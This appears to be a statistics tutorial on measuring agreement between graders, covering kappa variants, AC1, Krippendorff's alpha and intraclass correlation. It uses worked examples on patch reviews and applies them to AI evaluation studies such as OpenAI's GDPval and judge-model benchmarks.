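Some of that agreement would occur even if the graders assigned verdicts at random. A accepts 55% of patches and B accepts 50%. At those rates, random verdicts would lead both to accept 0.55 × 0.50 = 27.5% of the patches and both to reject 0.45 × 0.50 = 22.5%. Chance agreement is the sum, 50%.

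Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed in 1960, is the share of the remaining room for agreement that the reviewers actually filled:

kappa = (raw − chance) / (1 − chance) = (0.75 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.50

Kappa is 1 if the graders always agree, 0 if they agree as often as they would by chance, and negative if they agree less often than that.

A rough standard error is √(raw × (1 − raw) / *n*) / (1 − chance), where *n* is the number of patches. Here that is 0.043 / 0.50 = 0.087, so the 95% interval, 1.96 standard errors either way, is 0.33 to 0.67. With only 30 patches and the same proportions, the interval would be 0.19 to 0.81, which is too wide to be much use.

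This shortcut treats chance agreement as exactly known, although it depends on acceptance rates estimated from the same patches. *Large Sample Standard Errors of Kappa and Weighted Kappa* (Fleiss, Cohen and Everitt, 1969) showed that the formulas then in use were wrong, usually giving standard errors that were too large, and provided a valid formula. For these 100 patches, the shortcut and the valid formula both give an interval of 0.33 to 0.67.

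### The same agreement with a much lower kappa

Now suppose that most of the patches are good:

| | B accepts | B rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A accepts | 70 | 15 | 85 |
| A rejects | 10 | 5 | 15 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

The reviewers still disagree on 25 patches, so raw agreement stays at 0.75. But chance agreement rises to 0.85 × 0.80 + 0.15 × 0.20 = 0.71, and kappa falls to 0.04 / 0.29 = 0.14. The valid formula gives an interval of −0.08 to 0.36, while the shortcut gives −0.15 to 0.43.

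Reviewers A and B agreed on 75 of the 100 patches, accepting 70 and rejecting 5. This is hardly better than chance, since reviewers who accepted 85% and 80% of the patches at random would agree on about 71, accepting 68 and rejecting 3.

Statisticians call this the prevalence effect, or the kappa paradox. It also occurs when most patches are bad. In August 2025, METR's staff found none of 15 patches mergeable. If a second reviewer had accepted one of them, the two would have agreed on 14, but kappa would have been 0, as it is whenever only one reviewer gives every patch the same verdict. If the second reviewer had also rejected all 15, kappa would have been undefined, because chance agreement would have been 1 and the formula would have given 0 / 0.

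In *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), a study of AI harms that people describe on social media, two annotators checked the output of an automated pipeline and judged most of it correct. Kappa was 0.000 on the subsets where one annotator gave every item the same verdict. In *How Usable Are Geospatial Foundation Models?* (2026), raters agreed on 13 of 14 AI models for one attribute and on all 14 for another, and the paper reports a kappa of 0.00 for both. The second zero can't be right, because complete agreement makes kappa 1 if the scores vary and undefined if they don't. The software presumably replaced an undefined value with zero. *Clinical and healthcare systems-level interventions for postpartum hemorrhage prevention and management*, a systematic review, correctly reports kappa as undefined for two pairs of reviewers who excluded every article in their batch.

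Kappa can also fall without the reviewers getting any worse. Suppose each reviewer correctly judges 85% of the ready patches and 85% of the unready ones, and their mistakes are independent. They will agree on about 75% of patches, whatever share of them is ready. But kappa will be 0.49 if half the patches are ready, 0.38 if 80% are, 0.26 if 90% are and 0.15 if 95% are.

The low value reflects a real problem, even though it looks unfair to the reviewers. If 95 of 100 patches are ready, each reviewer wrongly rejects about 14 of them and correctly rejects about 4 of the 5 unready ones. More than three quarters of the rejections are then mistakes, so a single rejection is not a reliable sign that a patch is unready. Reliability also falls when the items are nearly alike. Landis and Koch (1977), in *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data*, describe kappa as directly analogous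 to the intraclass correlation, a standard measure of reliability. *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* (2023) quotes a similar defence from Kraemer and colleagues, that high reliability is very hard to achieve with any measure when the subjects are very homogeneous.

Kappa therefore depends on both the reviewers and the set of patches. A study with a kappa of 0.26 may have used reviewers just as good as those in a study with a kappa of 0.49.

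Statisticians have proposed several remedies. Their results for the two sets of patches are:

| Statistic | Balanced verdicts | Mostly acceptances |
|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.50 | 0.14 |
| Agreement on acceptances | 0.76 | 0.85 |
| Agreement on rejections | 0.74 | 0.29 |
| Prevalence-adjusted kappa | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.50 | 0.65 |

### Separate agreement on acceptances and rejections

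Cicchetti and Feinstein, who described the paradox in 1990, suggested measuring agreement on each verdict separately:

agreement on acceptances = 2 × both accept / (A's acceptances + B's acceptances)

For the mostly good patches, agreement on acceptances is 140 / (85 + 80) = 0.85, and agreement on rejections is 10 / (15 + 20) = 0.29. If you pick one of the 35 rejections at random, there is a 29% chance that the other reviewer also rejected that patch.

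This method shows which verdict graders agree on less. A single figure for overall agreement mixes the two verdicts, just as accuracy mixes sensitivity and specificity. The distinction matters to anyone who plans to act on rejections, for instance by sending rejected patches back to a model for another attempt, because a second reviewer would usually not confirm the rejection.

The main drawback is that neither figure allows for chance. Reviewers who gave the same numbers of verdicts at random would reach 0.82 on acceptances and 0.17 on rejections, so the 0.85 is barely above chance. Correcting either figure for chance in the same way as kappa gives 0.14, the value of kappa itself. The two figures therefore help to explain a low kappa, but they are not evidence against it. The figure for the rarer verdict is also imprecise, because it is based on few patches.

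### Prevalence-adjusted kappa

Byrt, Bishop and Carlin proposed a different remedy in 1993. They replace the two kinds of agreement with their average and do the same for the two kinds of disagreement. The 70 joint acceptances and 5 joint rejections become 37.5 each, and the 15 and 10 disagreements become 12.5 each. Chance agreement in the adjusted table is always 0.50, so the calculation reduces to

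prevalence-adjusted kappa = 2 × raw − 1

This gives 0.50 for both sets. It depends on the mix of patches only through raw agreement. For the two reviewers who are right 85% of the time, it is 0.49 whether half or nearly all of the patches are ready. No other chance-corrected figure in the table has this property.

But the adjusted figure adds no information to raw agreement, since the 0.50 can be calculated from the 75% agreement rate alone. It also describes a hypothetical balanced set of patches rather than the set that was reviewed. Two reviewers who each accept 95% of patches at random would agree on about 90% and have a prevalence-adjusted kappa of 0.81, even though they can't tell good patches from bad.

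The adjustment is more useful for explaining an ordinary kappa. Let *P* be the difference between the shares of joint acceptances and joint rejections, and *B* the difference between the two reviewers' acceptance rates. Then

kappa = (2 × raw − 1 − *P*² + *B*²) / (1 − *P*² + *B*²)

For the mostly good patches, *P* is 0.70 − 0.05 = 0.65 and *B* is 0.85 − 0.80 = 0.05, so kappa is (0.50 − 0.4225 + 0.0025) / (1 − 0.4225 + 0.0025) = 0.14. *P* accounts for nearly all of the fall from 0.50.

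Oddly, the formula can also give a higher kappa when the reviewers differ more in severity. Suppose all 25 disagreements are patches that A accepts and B rejects. Raw agreement is still 0.75, but *B* rises to 0.25 and kappa rises from 0.14 to 0.22. Such one-sided disagreements suggest that B is stricter, which training might fix. This difference is visible in the acceptance rates, 95% for A and 70% for B, but not in kappa alone.

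### Gwet's AC1

Gwet (2008), in *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement*, argues that kappa overestimates chance agreement because it treats every verdict as a possible guess. Reviewers are certain about some patches, and their agreement on those isn't due to chance.

Gwet's model assumes that a reviewer who is certain is right, and that a reviewer who isn't flips a fair coin. Chance agreement can then occur only on patches where at least one reviewer flips, and half of these will end in agreement. Nobody can observe how many such patches there are. But coin flips push acceptance rates towards 50%, so Gwet takes lopsided verdicts as a sign that reviewers seldom guessed. If *m* is the average of the two acceptance rates, the estimated share of patches with a guess is 4*m*(1 − *m*), and

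chance agreement = 2*m*(1 − *m*)

AC1 uses this in place of kappa's chance agreement. For the mostly good patches, *m* is 0.825, so chance agreement is 0.29 instead of kappa's 0.71, and AC1 is (0.75 − 0.29) / (1 − 0.29) = 0.65.

In Gwet's main example, two raters judge whether each of 125 people has a trait. They both say yes for 118 people and disagree about the other 7, so they never both say no. They agree 94.4% of the time, yet kappa is about −0.02. AC1 is about 0.94, which Gwet considers far more consistent with the data.

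Whether a value near zero is a fair description depends on what the raters are for. If these were verdicts on patches, the two reviewers would have rejected seven patches between them without agreeing on any of those rejections. The near-zero value is therefore fair if the aim is to learn whether the reviewers can find bad patches. Someone who only wants to know how often a second opinion would change the verdict can use the 94.4% agreement figure instead.

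Vach and Gerke (2023), in *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa*, make the more basic objection that AC1 compares observed agreement with expected disagreement, which they find counterintuitive. It does so because 2*m*(1 − *m*) is also the probability that two independent reviewers with the same acceptance rate *disagree*. As verdicts become more lopsided, chance agreement becomes more likely, but AC1 rises if raw agreement stays the same.

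In their example, two raters each say yes 90% of the time. If they never both say no, they agree 80% of the time, the lowest agreement possible at those rates. Kappa is −0.11, but AC1 is 0.76. Two reviewers who each accept a random 95% of patches have an even higher AC1 of 0.90.

Gwet also ran simulations in which 95% of people had the trait and the raters sometimes guessed. AC1 came within about 2% of the true value on average, while kappa was between 32% and 60% too low. Vach and Gerke reply that this is to be expected, because Gwet defined the true value using the model behind AC1. *Multi-Label Agreement* (2026) describes the debate as still open and cites simulations by Konstantinidis and colleagues in which AC1 often varied less from sample to sample than several versions of kappa. This is an advantage with small, lopsided samples, but only if AC1 estimates the quantity you want.

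Vach and Gerke have the stronger case when the task is grading patches. A reviewer who can't decide about a patch is unlikely to flip a coin, and will probably accept it if most patches in the project are fine. Lopsided verdicts could then be a sign of more guessing, but Gwet's formula gives a lower estimate of guessing for them. A study of merge-readiness also needs reviewers who can tell ready patches from unready ones, and AC1 can be close to 1 even when they can't.

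### Three or more reviewers

Fleiss' kappa extends the calculation to larger groups. Suppose three reviewers each judge 100 patches:

| Reviewers who accept | Patches | Pairs of reviewers that agree |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 45 | 3 of 3 |
| 2 | 15 | 1 of 3 |
| 1 | 15 | 1 of 3 |
| 0 | 25 | 3 of 3 |

1. **Raw agreement** is the average share of pairs that agree. The 70 unanimous patches count fully and the 30 split ones count one third each, which gives (70 + 10) / 100 = 0.80.
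2. **Chance agreement** uses the acceptance rate of all reviewers together. They gave 45 × 3 + 15 × 2 + 15 = 180 acceptances out of 300 verdicts, or 60%. Two random verdicts agree with probability 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52.
3. **Fleiss' kappa** is (0.80 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) = 0.58.

Fleiss' kappa uses one acceptance rate for all reviewers, so with two reviewers it equals an older coefficient, Scott's pi, rather than Cohen's kappa. Fleiss' and Cohen's kappa differ little unless one reviewer is much stricter than the other. For the mostly good patches, Fleiss' kappa is 0.13 and Cohen's is 0.14. If the same reviewer accepts the patch in all 25 disagreements, Fleiss' kappa stays at 0.13 but Cohen's rises to 0.22. A study should therefore name the coefficient it used.

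Confidence intervals for kappa need care because some software, including SPSS, reports a standard error that is unsuitable for them. Gwet (2020), in *Large-Sample Variance of Fleiss Generalized Kappa*, points out that this widely used standard error, from 1979, is valid only for testing whether there is any agreement beyond chance. In simulations with seven raters and five categories, nominal 95% intervals based on it contained the true value only 56–60% of the time, compared with 93–95% for intervals based on Gwet's own formula.

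For the three reviewers above, the correct interval is 0.46 to 0.71 and the 1979 formula gives 0.47 to 0.70, so the mistake would have little effect. It matters more with larger groups of reviewers, because the 1979 standard error keeps shrinking as reviewers are added, even though the number of patches still limits precision.

Fleiss' kappa can also hide one unusual reviewer. The 80% raw agreement could mean that each pair agrees on 80% of patches. Or A and B could agree on 90%, with C agreeing with each of them on only 75%. C would then be the odd one out on 20 of the 30 split patches, and it would be worth finding out why. Publishing the table for each pair makes this visible. (Krippendorff's alpha is a related coefficient that also copes with missing verdicts, and weighted kappa gives partial credit for near misses on a scale.)

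### What counts as good agreement

Many studies describe their kappa using labels from Landis and Koch:

| Label | Range of kappa |
|---|---|
| Almost perfect | Above 0.80 |
| Substantial | Above 0.60, up to 0.80 |
| Moderate | Above 0.40, up to 0.60 |
| Fair | Above 0.20, up to 0.40 |
| Slight | From 0 up to 0.20 |
| Poor | Negative |

Landis and Koch offered no evidence for these divisions, which they called "clearly arbitrary". They introduced the divisions as benchmarks for discussing one example, in which two neurologists sorted patients into four categories by how likely they were to have multiple sclerosis. Other researchers have proposed scales with different boundaries.

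The labels make most studies look more precise than they are. A kappa of 0.50 is "moderate", but its interval of 0.33 to 0.67 extends from "fair" to "substantial". The label can also depend on the coefficient, so a researcher who chooses the coefficient after seeing the results can often choose the label. For the mostly good patches, the same 100 pairs of verdicts are "slight" by kappa, "moderate" by the prevalence-adjusted kappa and "substantial" by AC1. In *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1*, which Gwet co-wrote, one pair of raters diagnosing a personality disorder had a "moderate" kappa of 0.565 and a "substantial" AC1 of 0.757. Vach and Gerke object to using the labels for AC1 because it is usually higher than kappa and Landis and Koch didn't design them for it.

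*Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa* emphasises that how high kappa should be depends on how people will use the verdicts. Suppose half the patches are ready, two equally good reviewers make independent mistakes, and kappa is 0.50. Each reviewer must then be right about 85% of the time. That may be good enough for comparing two AI systems, because a true difference of 20 percentage points in merge-readiness would appear as about 14 points, which a large study could still detect. One reviewer's word would be a poor basis for merging patches into payroll software, since about one verdict in seven would be wrong.

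Both calculations assume independent mistakes. If the reviewers share a blind spot, even a kappa above 0.80 can hide it.

### What to report

A study with accept or reject verdicts should report four things together:

- **The full table** of joint verdicts, or one table per pair of reviewers. It takes four numbers, and readers who prefer another coefficient can calculate it themselves.
- **Raw agreement,** which is easy to understand and tells readers how often a second reviewer would have given the same verdict.
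- **One chance-corrected figure.** Cohen's kappa is a sensible default for two reviewers and Fleiss' kappa for more. The researchers should choose it before they see the verdicts.
- **The 95% interval** for that figure, from a formula that doesn't assume zero agreement.

If one verdict is rare, it is useful to report agreement on that verdict as well, and kappa's confidence interval needs more caution. In Gwet's 2008 simulations with 20 items and 95% of people having the trait, the usual formula gave kappa a standard error of about 0.18, when the true one was 0.39. A study that small can report its table of verdicts, but its kappa means very little.

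Researchers should also explain how they chose the patches that both reviewers judged. *Some common errors of experimental design, interpretation and inference in agreement studies*, by Erdmann, De Mast and Warrens, lists non-random sampling as a common mistake that can seriously bias the result. Choosing only difficult patches will usually make agreement look worse than it is in the whole study. Adding known-bad patches until half the set is unready is a good test of whether reviewers can recognise them, but it also raises kappa. For the reviewers who are right 85% of the time, kappa would be 0.49 in the balanced set and 0.26 in a study where 90% of patches are ready. Researchers should therefore report the random and added patches in separate tables.

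A report on the mostly good patches could read: "Two maintainers independently reviewed 100 randomly chosen patches. Both accepted 70, both rejected 5, A alone accepted 15 and B alone accepted 10. They agreed on 75% (Cohen's kappa 0.14, 95% interval −0.08 to 0.36). When one maintainer rejected a patch, the other also rejected it 29% of the time."

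## Agreement on scales, preferences and incomplete data

Cohen's kappa counts every disagreement equally, which makes sense when the only verdicts are accept and reject, but less sense on a longer scale. Two graders who give a report's evidence a 2 and a 3 out of 3 nearly agree, while two who give it a 0 and a 3 have made opposite judgments. Preferences have the same problem when graders may call a tie, because a grader who prefers essay A is closer to one who calls a tie than to one who prefers essay B.

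### Weighted kappa

Suppose two graders compare 100 pairs of essays by AI systems X and Y. Each grader prefers X's essay 40 times, prefers Y's 40 times and calls 20 ties. They give the same verdict on 68 pairs. The other 32 could all be pairs where one grader calls a tie and the other doesn't, or they could all be pairs where the graders prefer opposite essays. Either way, chance agreement is 0.4² + 0.2² + 0.4² = 0.36, so kappa is (0.68 − 0.36) / (1 − 0.36) = 0.50.

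Cohen (1968), in *Weighted kappa*, extended the statistic to give partial credit for near misses. It can be written as

weighted kappa = 1 − observed disagreement / chance disagreement

where each disagreement counts in proportion to a weight. Linear weights grow with the distance between the verdicts, so a near miss counts ½ and a reversal counts 1. Quadratic weights grow with the square of the distance, so a near miss counts only ¼.

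Random verdicts in these proportions would produce 32% reversals and 32% near misses. With linear weights, a near miss counts as half a reversal, so chance disagreement is 0.32 + 0.32/2 = 0.48. If all 32 actual disagreements are near misses, observed disagreement is 0.16 and weighted kappa is 1 − 0.16/0.48 = 0.67.

| Statistic | 32 near misses | 32 reversals |
|---|---|---|
| Unweighted kappa | 0.50 | 0.50 |
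| Linear weights | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Quadratic weights | 0.80 | 0.20 |

Linear weights suit preferences if the study counts a tie as half a win, because changing a win to a loss then shifts the win rate twice as much as changing either to a tie. Quadratic weights suit ratings where large errors are especially harmful.

Researchers should choose the weights for kappa before they see the scores. *Weighted Kappas for 3 × 3 Tables* (Warrens, 2013) reports that, on ordered scales, linear weights almost always give a higher value than no weights, and quadratic weights a higher one still. In one of its examples, two raters classified 1,734 medical test results as negative, low positive or high positive. Kappa was 0.68 without weights, 0.76 with linear weights and 0.83 with quadratic weights. By Landis and Koch's labels, the first two values are "substantial" agreement and the third is "almost perfect",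 and Warrens warns against using the same guidelines for all versions of kappa.

### Krippendorff's alpha and missing scores

Weighted kappa in this form requires two graders who have both scored every item. Large studies often divide the items among many graders, so most of the possible scores are missing. Krippendorff's alpha is designed for this:

alpha = 1 − observed disagreement / expected disagreement

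Observed disagreement is how much the scores for the same item differ. Expected disagreement is how much scores differ when we pair them regardless of item. On an evenly spaced scale, the usual measure of difference is the squared distance between two scores.

Here three graders have scored some of six reports from 0 to 3:

| Report | Grader A | Grader B | Grader C | Average squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
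| 1 | 3 | 3 | – | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 1 | – | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | – | 1 |
| 5 | – | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 6 | 3 | – | – | – |

1. **Drop report 6,** because a single score can't agree or disagree with anything. This leaves 11 scores.
2. **Observed disagreement** is the average of the last column, weighted by the number of scores each report has: (3 × 0.67 + 2 × 1) / 11 = 0.36.
3. **Expected disagreement** uses all 55 pairs that the 11 scores can form. Their squared differences add up to 106, and 106 / 55 = 1.93.
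4. **Alpha** is 1 − 0.36 / 1.93 = 0.81.

Now suppose grader B had given report 4 a 3 instead of a 1, turning a near miss into a reversal. Observed disagreement would rise to 1.82 and expected disagreement to 2.00, so alpha would fall to 0.09. A version of alpha that ignores the order of the scores would barely change, falling from 0.53 to 0.52. (That one score can have such a large effect also shows that six reports are far too few.)

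Krippendorff's alpha also has an ordinal version, which assumes only that the scores are in order and measures the distance between two scores by how many of the study's scores lie between them. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, works through an example with four observers, 12 items and 7 of the 48 possible scores missing. Alpha is 0.743 if the scores are treated as unordered categories, 0.815 if they are treated as ordinal and 0.849 if they are treated as evenly spaced. Researchers should therefore report which version they used.

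*Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data* (Hayes and Krippendorff, 2007) shows how to report the uncertainty in alpha. Five observers rated the tone of 40 newspaper articles from 0 to 3, giving 159 of the 200 possible ratings. Ordinal alpha was 0.76. Hayes and Krippendorff recalculated alpha on 10,000 random resamples of the data, a method called bootstrapping, and got a 95% confidence interval of 0.71 to 0.81. They also estimated the probability that the true alpha was below a required minimum, which was about 1% for 0.70 and 95% for 0.80. These estimates are more useful than a test of whether agreement is better than chance, which is a very low standard.

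The interval comes from resampling pairs of ratings, but pairs from the same article aren't independent, so it is probably too narrow. Resampling whole articles would be safer.

Missing scores distort measured agreement when the reasons they are missing are related to the items. If graders skip the reports they find confusing, the remaining scores will agree better than a full set would. Assigning reports to graders at random and recording every skipped report avoids most of this problem.

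### How OpenAI graded professional work

Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) collected 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations for *GDPval*, OpenAI's benchmark of office work. They published 220 of the tasks and compared AI systems on those. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based each task on real work, such as writing a legal brief or a nursing care plan. The 220 tasks each take a professional almost seven hours on average.

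Each model attempted each of the 220 tasks three times. People in the relevant occupation then saw the request, any reference files and the unlabelled deliverables, including one made by a human professional. They ranked the deliverables and explained their choices. Three different people graded each attempt, so each model needed 3 × 3 × 220 = 1,980 comparisons. A comparison took over an hour on average, so grading one model took about as many hours as a full-time employee works in a year.

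OpenAI tested four of its own models (GPT-5, o3, o4-mini and GPT-4o) and three from competitors (Claude Opus 4.1, Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro). Claude Opus 4.1 did best, with 47.6% of its deliverables rated as good as the professional's or better.

These models are now well over a year old. OpenAI released the first version of GDPval on 25 September 2025, according to Axios' *Bots are elbowing out humans in skill at office work* (2025). Patwardhan and colleagues presented updated results in a poster at ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference, where the best model won or tied about 74% of the time. OpenAI reported no GDPval result for GPT-6 Astra, according to an EconoTimes article from October 2026. systems-analysis.ru's *GDPval-AA v2* describes a later variant that uses a rotating panel of three judge models. The agreement figures below come from the 2025 study.

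The blinding was imperfect because OpenAI removed model names from the files but left the style and content unchanged. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok sometimes mentioned its own name. Over half of the PDFs that GPT-5 produced also contained stray black squares until OpenAI improved the prompt.

Graders could be influenced just by noticing which deliverable came from a person, even if they didn't recognise the particular model. If they shared a distrust of AI work, recognising it would have lowered the models' win rates and raised the agreement between graders. OpenAI was right not to rewrite the deliverables, since layout is part of their quality. Asking graders to guess the source after they had submitted their rankings would have shown how far the blinding had failed.

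### GDPval's agreement figures, corrected for chance

OpenAI also trained an automated grader, based on GPT-5, to make the same comparisons. To measure agreement, Patwardhan and colleagues scored each judgment 1 if the grader preferred the model's work, 0.5 for a tie and 0 if the grader preferred the human's. Then

agreement = 1 − average absolute difference between two graders' scores

Human graders agreed with each other 70.8% of the time by this measure, and the automated grader agreed with them 65.7% of the time. OpenAI describes its grader as only 5% below the human level.

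OpenAI's formula sensibly gives half credit for near misses, but it doesn't correct for chance. Patwardhan and colleagues write that Cohen's kappa, Fleiss' kappa and Krippendorff's alpha are "less directly applicable" because the scores are ordinal. This is a fair objection to the unweighted kappas, but Cohen introduced weighted kappa for disagreements of different sizes, and alpha has an ordinal version. The formula gives the raw agreement that linearly weighted kappa starts from, so it lacks only the correction for chance. The R package *krippendorffsalpha* could also make that correction, since it accepts user-defined distances.

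Suppose graders prefer the model's work 40% of the time, call a tie 10% of the time and prefer the human's work 50% of the time, which is close to Claude Opus 4.1's result. Two graders who gave verdicts at random in these proportions would reverse each other on 2 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 40% of comparisons and narrowly miss on 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 18%. Their average difference would be 0.40 + 0.18/2 = 0.49, so chance agreement is 51%. The corrected figures are:

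- **Two people:** (0.708 − 0.51) / 0.49 = 0.40
- **A person and the automated grader:** (0.657 − 0.51) / 0.49 = 0.30

The correction widens the gap between the automated grader and the human level from 5 points to 10. Before the correction, the grader reaches 93% of the human level, but only about 74% afterward. The human figure is also modest, despite the experience and time behind each judgment.

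The result depends heavily on how often the models won:

| Wins, ties, losses | Chance agreement | Two people, corrected | Automated grader, corrected | Raw agreement if a grader always prefers the human's work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40%, 10%, 50% | 51% | 0.40 | 0.30 | 55% |
| 30%, 10%, 60% | 55% | 0.35 | 0.24 | 65% |
| 20%, 10%, 70% | 63% | 0.21 | 0.07 | 75% |

Patwardhan and colleagues report win rates of 12.5% for GPT-4o, 29.1% for o4-mini, 35.2% for o3 and 39.0% for GPT-5, an average of 29%. The middle row may therefore be closer to the truth for OpenAI's models. In that row, a grader that always preferred the human's work would agree with people 65% of the time, almost the same as the automated grader's 65.7%. Such a grader would be useless for comparing models, and its chance-corrected agreement would be zero.

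The automated grader may still be useful, since 0.24 is some agreement. But we can't conclude much from its being within five points of people until we know how much agreement chance would produce.

The prevalence effect is strongest for weak models. Patwardhan and colleagues found that graders agreed most about the least capable models, partly because they seldom preferred those models' work. If each of two graders has a model winning 10% of comparisons, tying 5% and losing 85%, they would agree 73.5% of the time by chance.

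A second set of judgments gives a rough check on the human figure of 0.40. OpenAI had other professionals look again at tasks that GPT-5 had lost, and in 23% of their ratings they judged GPT-5's work better. If their opinions had been unrelated to the first graders', we would expect about 39%, GPT-5's overall win rate. The corrected agreement is then 1 − 0.23/0.39 = 0.41. This may be too high, because the rating was defined as disagreeing with the original grader, so the second group probably knew what the first had decided. They also had no option to call a tie.

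The comparison with people makes the automated grader look better than it is in other ways. OpenAI excluded 12 of the 220 tasks because the grader often couldn't grade them, for example because they required internet access. The grader also agreed less with people about the output of capable OpenAI models. Patwardhan and colleagues link this to evidence that models favour their own responses, which makes the grader a poor choice for comparing OpenAI's models with competitors'. The researchers recommend human grading and don't consider the automated grader a full substitute.

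An automated grader could agree with people more often than they agree with each other. Suppose 80% of professionals would prefer the same deliverable in every comparison. Two professionals chosen at random would agree 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time, but a judge model that always made the majority's choice would agree with a random professional 80% of the time. A model that matches the human agreement rate could therefore replace one grader, but its judgments might still be improved.

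### The same measure in other studies

Singh and colleagues used OpenAI's measure on pass or fail criteria, where it is just raw agreement because there are no near misses. Their automated grader agreed with the experts 96.2% of the time, compared with 99.8% between experts. The paper describes this as matching 96.4% of the human level, but the automated grader disagreed with an expert 19 times as often as another expert did (3.8% against 0.2%). Some of these errors came from rejecting answers that the experts considered equivalent, or from reading the code of an interactive deliverable without running it.

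Even so, 96.2% agreement is high. If passes and failures were about equally common, as the experts' Fleiss' kappa of 0.996 suggests, the chance-corrected figure is about 0.92. After correction, Singh's automated grader did far better than OpenAI's, although before correction both trail people by a similar number of percentage points. The two graders had very different tasks, and checking a stated criterion is easier than choosing the better of two legal briefs.

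Raw agreement is also misleadingly high on MT-Bench, a benchmark commonly used to test how well judge models choose between AI answers. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) tested 21 judge models on it and found that raw agreement exceeded kappa by 34 to 41 percentage points. The best judge agreed with the benchmark's labels 84.9% of the time but had a kappa of 0.51.

The paper attributes such large gaps to balanced labels, but balanced labels lower chance agreement. The best judge's two figures imply 69% chance agreement. With two labels, that would mean one label made up about 81% of the verdicts. If the labels were evenly split, chance agreement would be 50% and the judge's kappa would be 0.70.

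### Different agreement on different criteria

One agreement figure for a whole study can hide large differences between its criteria. Qiu and colleagues collected three ratings of each of 90 pairs of AI responses. Eight raters first judged how similar each pair was overall, from 1 to 5. A day later they judged the same pairs separately for meaning (what the responses said) and form (how they were written and laid out). Each person rated only 33 or 34 pairs, so more than 60% of the possible ratings were missing in each round. The researchers measured agreement with ordinal alpha. Raters were much more consistent with themselves than with each other.

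| | Form | Overall | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha between people | 0.61 | 0.37 | 0.33 |
| Two people within one point | 84.1% | 78.1% | 81.5% |
| Same rating when repeated | 18 of 24 | 16 of 24 | 19 of 24 |

Graders agreed much more on form than on meaning, probably because anyone can see whether both responses use headings and lists, while deciding whether they make the same point requires judging which differences matter. Even agreement on form was below Krippendorff's usual minimum of 0.667.

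The share of ratings within one point of each other hardly differs between the criteria, which makes it a poor substitute for alpha. Two raters who each chose 2, 3 or 4 at random would be within one point 78% of the time.

When people saw a pair again, they repeated their own ratings of meaning about as often as their ratings of form, so the low alpha for meaning probably reflects different personal standards more than carelessness. However, some raters may have remembered their answers, because a repeat could appear as few as 12 items after the original. The researchers swapped the two responses to make this harder.

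The study also included catch items, pairs of identical responses that anyone paying attention should rate 5. Raters gave a 5 in 46 of 48 cases and a 4 in the other two. Catch items can identify raters who click at random, but passing them does not show that raters share a standard for harder cases.

Finally, all eight raters judged three pairs with different content that the researchers had edited to share the same formatting features. These pairs averaged 3.9 for similarity of form and 2.1 for similarity of meaning, compared with 2.7 and 2.6 for ordinary low-similarity pairs, so the raters could ignore formatting when told to. Their overall ratings were slightly higher than for the ordinary pairs, at 2.4 compared with 2.1, which suggests that form influenced them when the instructions didn't say whether to consider it. A study of research reports could similarly include a few well-formatted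 reports with weak evidence.

Judge models' agreement with people varies by criterion too. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) used three judge models to assess responses to users showing signs of psychosis. The seven criteria included whether a response stigmatised the user and whether it validated a delusion. Kappa between the judge models and the human consensus averaged 0.66, but for individual criteria it ranged from 0.34 for one model to 1.00 for another. Someone who saw only the average might therefore trust a judge model on the criterion where it is least reliable.

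## Ratings on a numeric scale, and how many graders to use

Numeric ratings let researchers measure how well graders agree, work out how much of the disagreement comes from differences in how severely they score, and predict how much another grader would help. The usual statistic for this is the intraclass correlation, which is the reliability defined at the start, calculated from graders' scores.

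### The intraclass correlation

The calculation uses the earlier model of a score, with the same variances: 1 for the quality of the reports, 0.25 for severity and 0.64 for leftover disagreement. For a single grader there are two main forms:

absolute agreement = 1 / (1 + 0.25 + 0.64) = 0.53

consistency = 1 / (1 + 0.64) = 0.61

Absolute agreement counts differences in graders' severity as error. It is the right form if someone will compare the scores with a fixed standard, such as "4 or above is good enough", or if different people grade different reports. Consistency ignores those differences, which is fine when the same people grade everything and only the differences between reports matter. Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, note that consistency also estimates what absolute agreement would be if researchers could correct for severity. If the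 two figures are nearly equal, differences in severity probably matter little.

In *Automated grading of Linux/bash examinations using large language models*, Alonso-Carracedo, Fernandez-Boullon and colleagues (2026) measured absolute agreement between instructors but consistency between judge models and the instructors, because a model that always marks 0.3 points too low is easy to correct. That is sensible, but the two figures aren't directly comparable, since consistency is usually higher.

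The variances come from a standard method called analysis of variance. If four graders all score the same 100 reports, it produces three quantities, called mean squares:

| Mean square | How to calculate it | Expected value here |
|---|---|---|
| Reports | 4 × the variance of the reports' average scores | 4 × 1 + 0.64 = 4.64 |
| Graders | 100 × the variance of the graders' average scores | 100 × 0.25 + 0.64 = 25.64 |
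| Leftover | The variance that remains after removing both sets of averages | 0.64 |

Solving for the variances gives (4.64 − 0.64) / 4 = 1 for the reports and (25.64 − 0.64) / 100 = 0.25 for severity.

### How many graders to average

If *k* graders score each report independently and the study uses their average, both kinds of error variance shrink by a factor of *k*:

absolute agreement of the average = 1 / (1 + 0.89 / *k*)

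| Graders averaged | Absolute agreement | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.53 | 0.61 |
| 2 | 0.69 | 0.76 |
| 3 | 0.77 | 0.82 |
| 4 | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| 8 | 0.90 | 0.93 |

A target of 0.80 requires the error variance to be at most a quarter of the variance between reports. For absolute agreement, 0.89 / *k* must be at most 0.25, so *k* must be at least 3.56, and four graders are needed. Three are enough for consistency.

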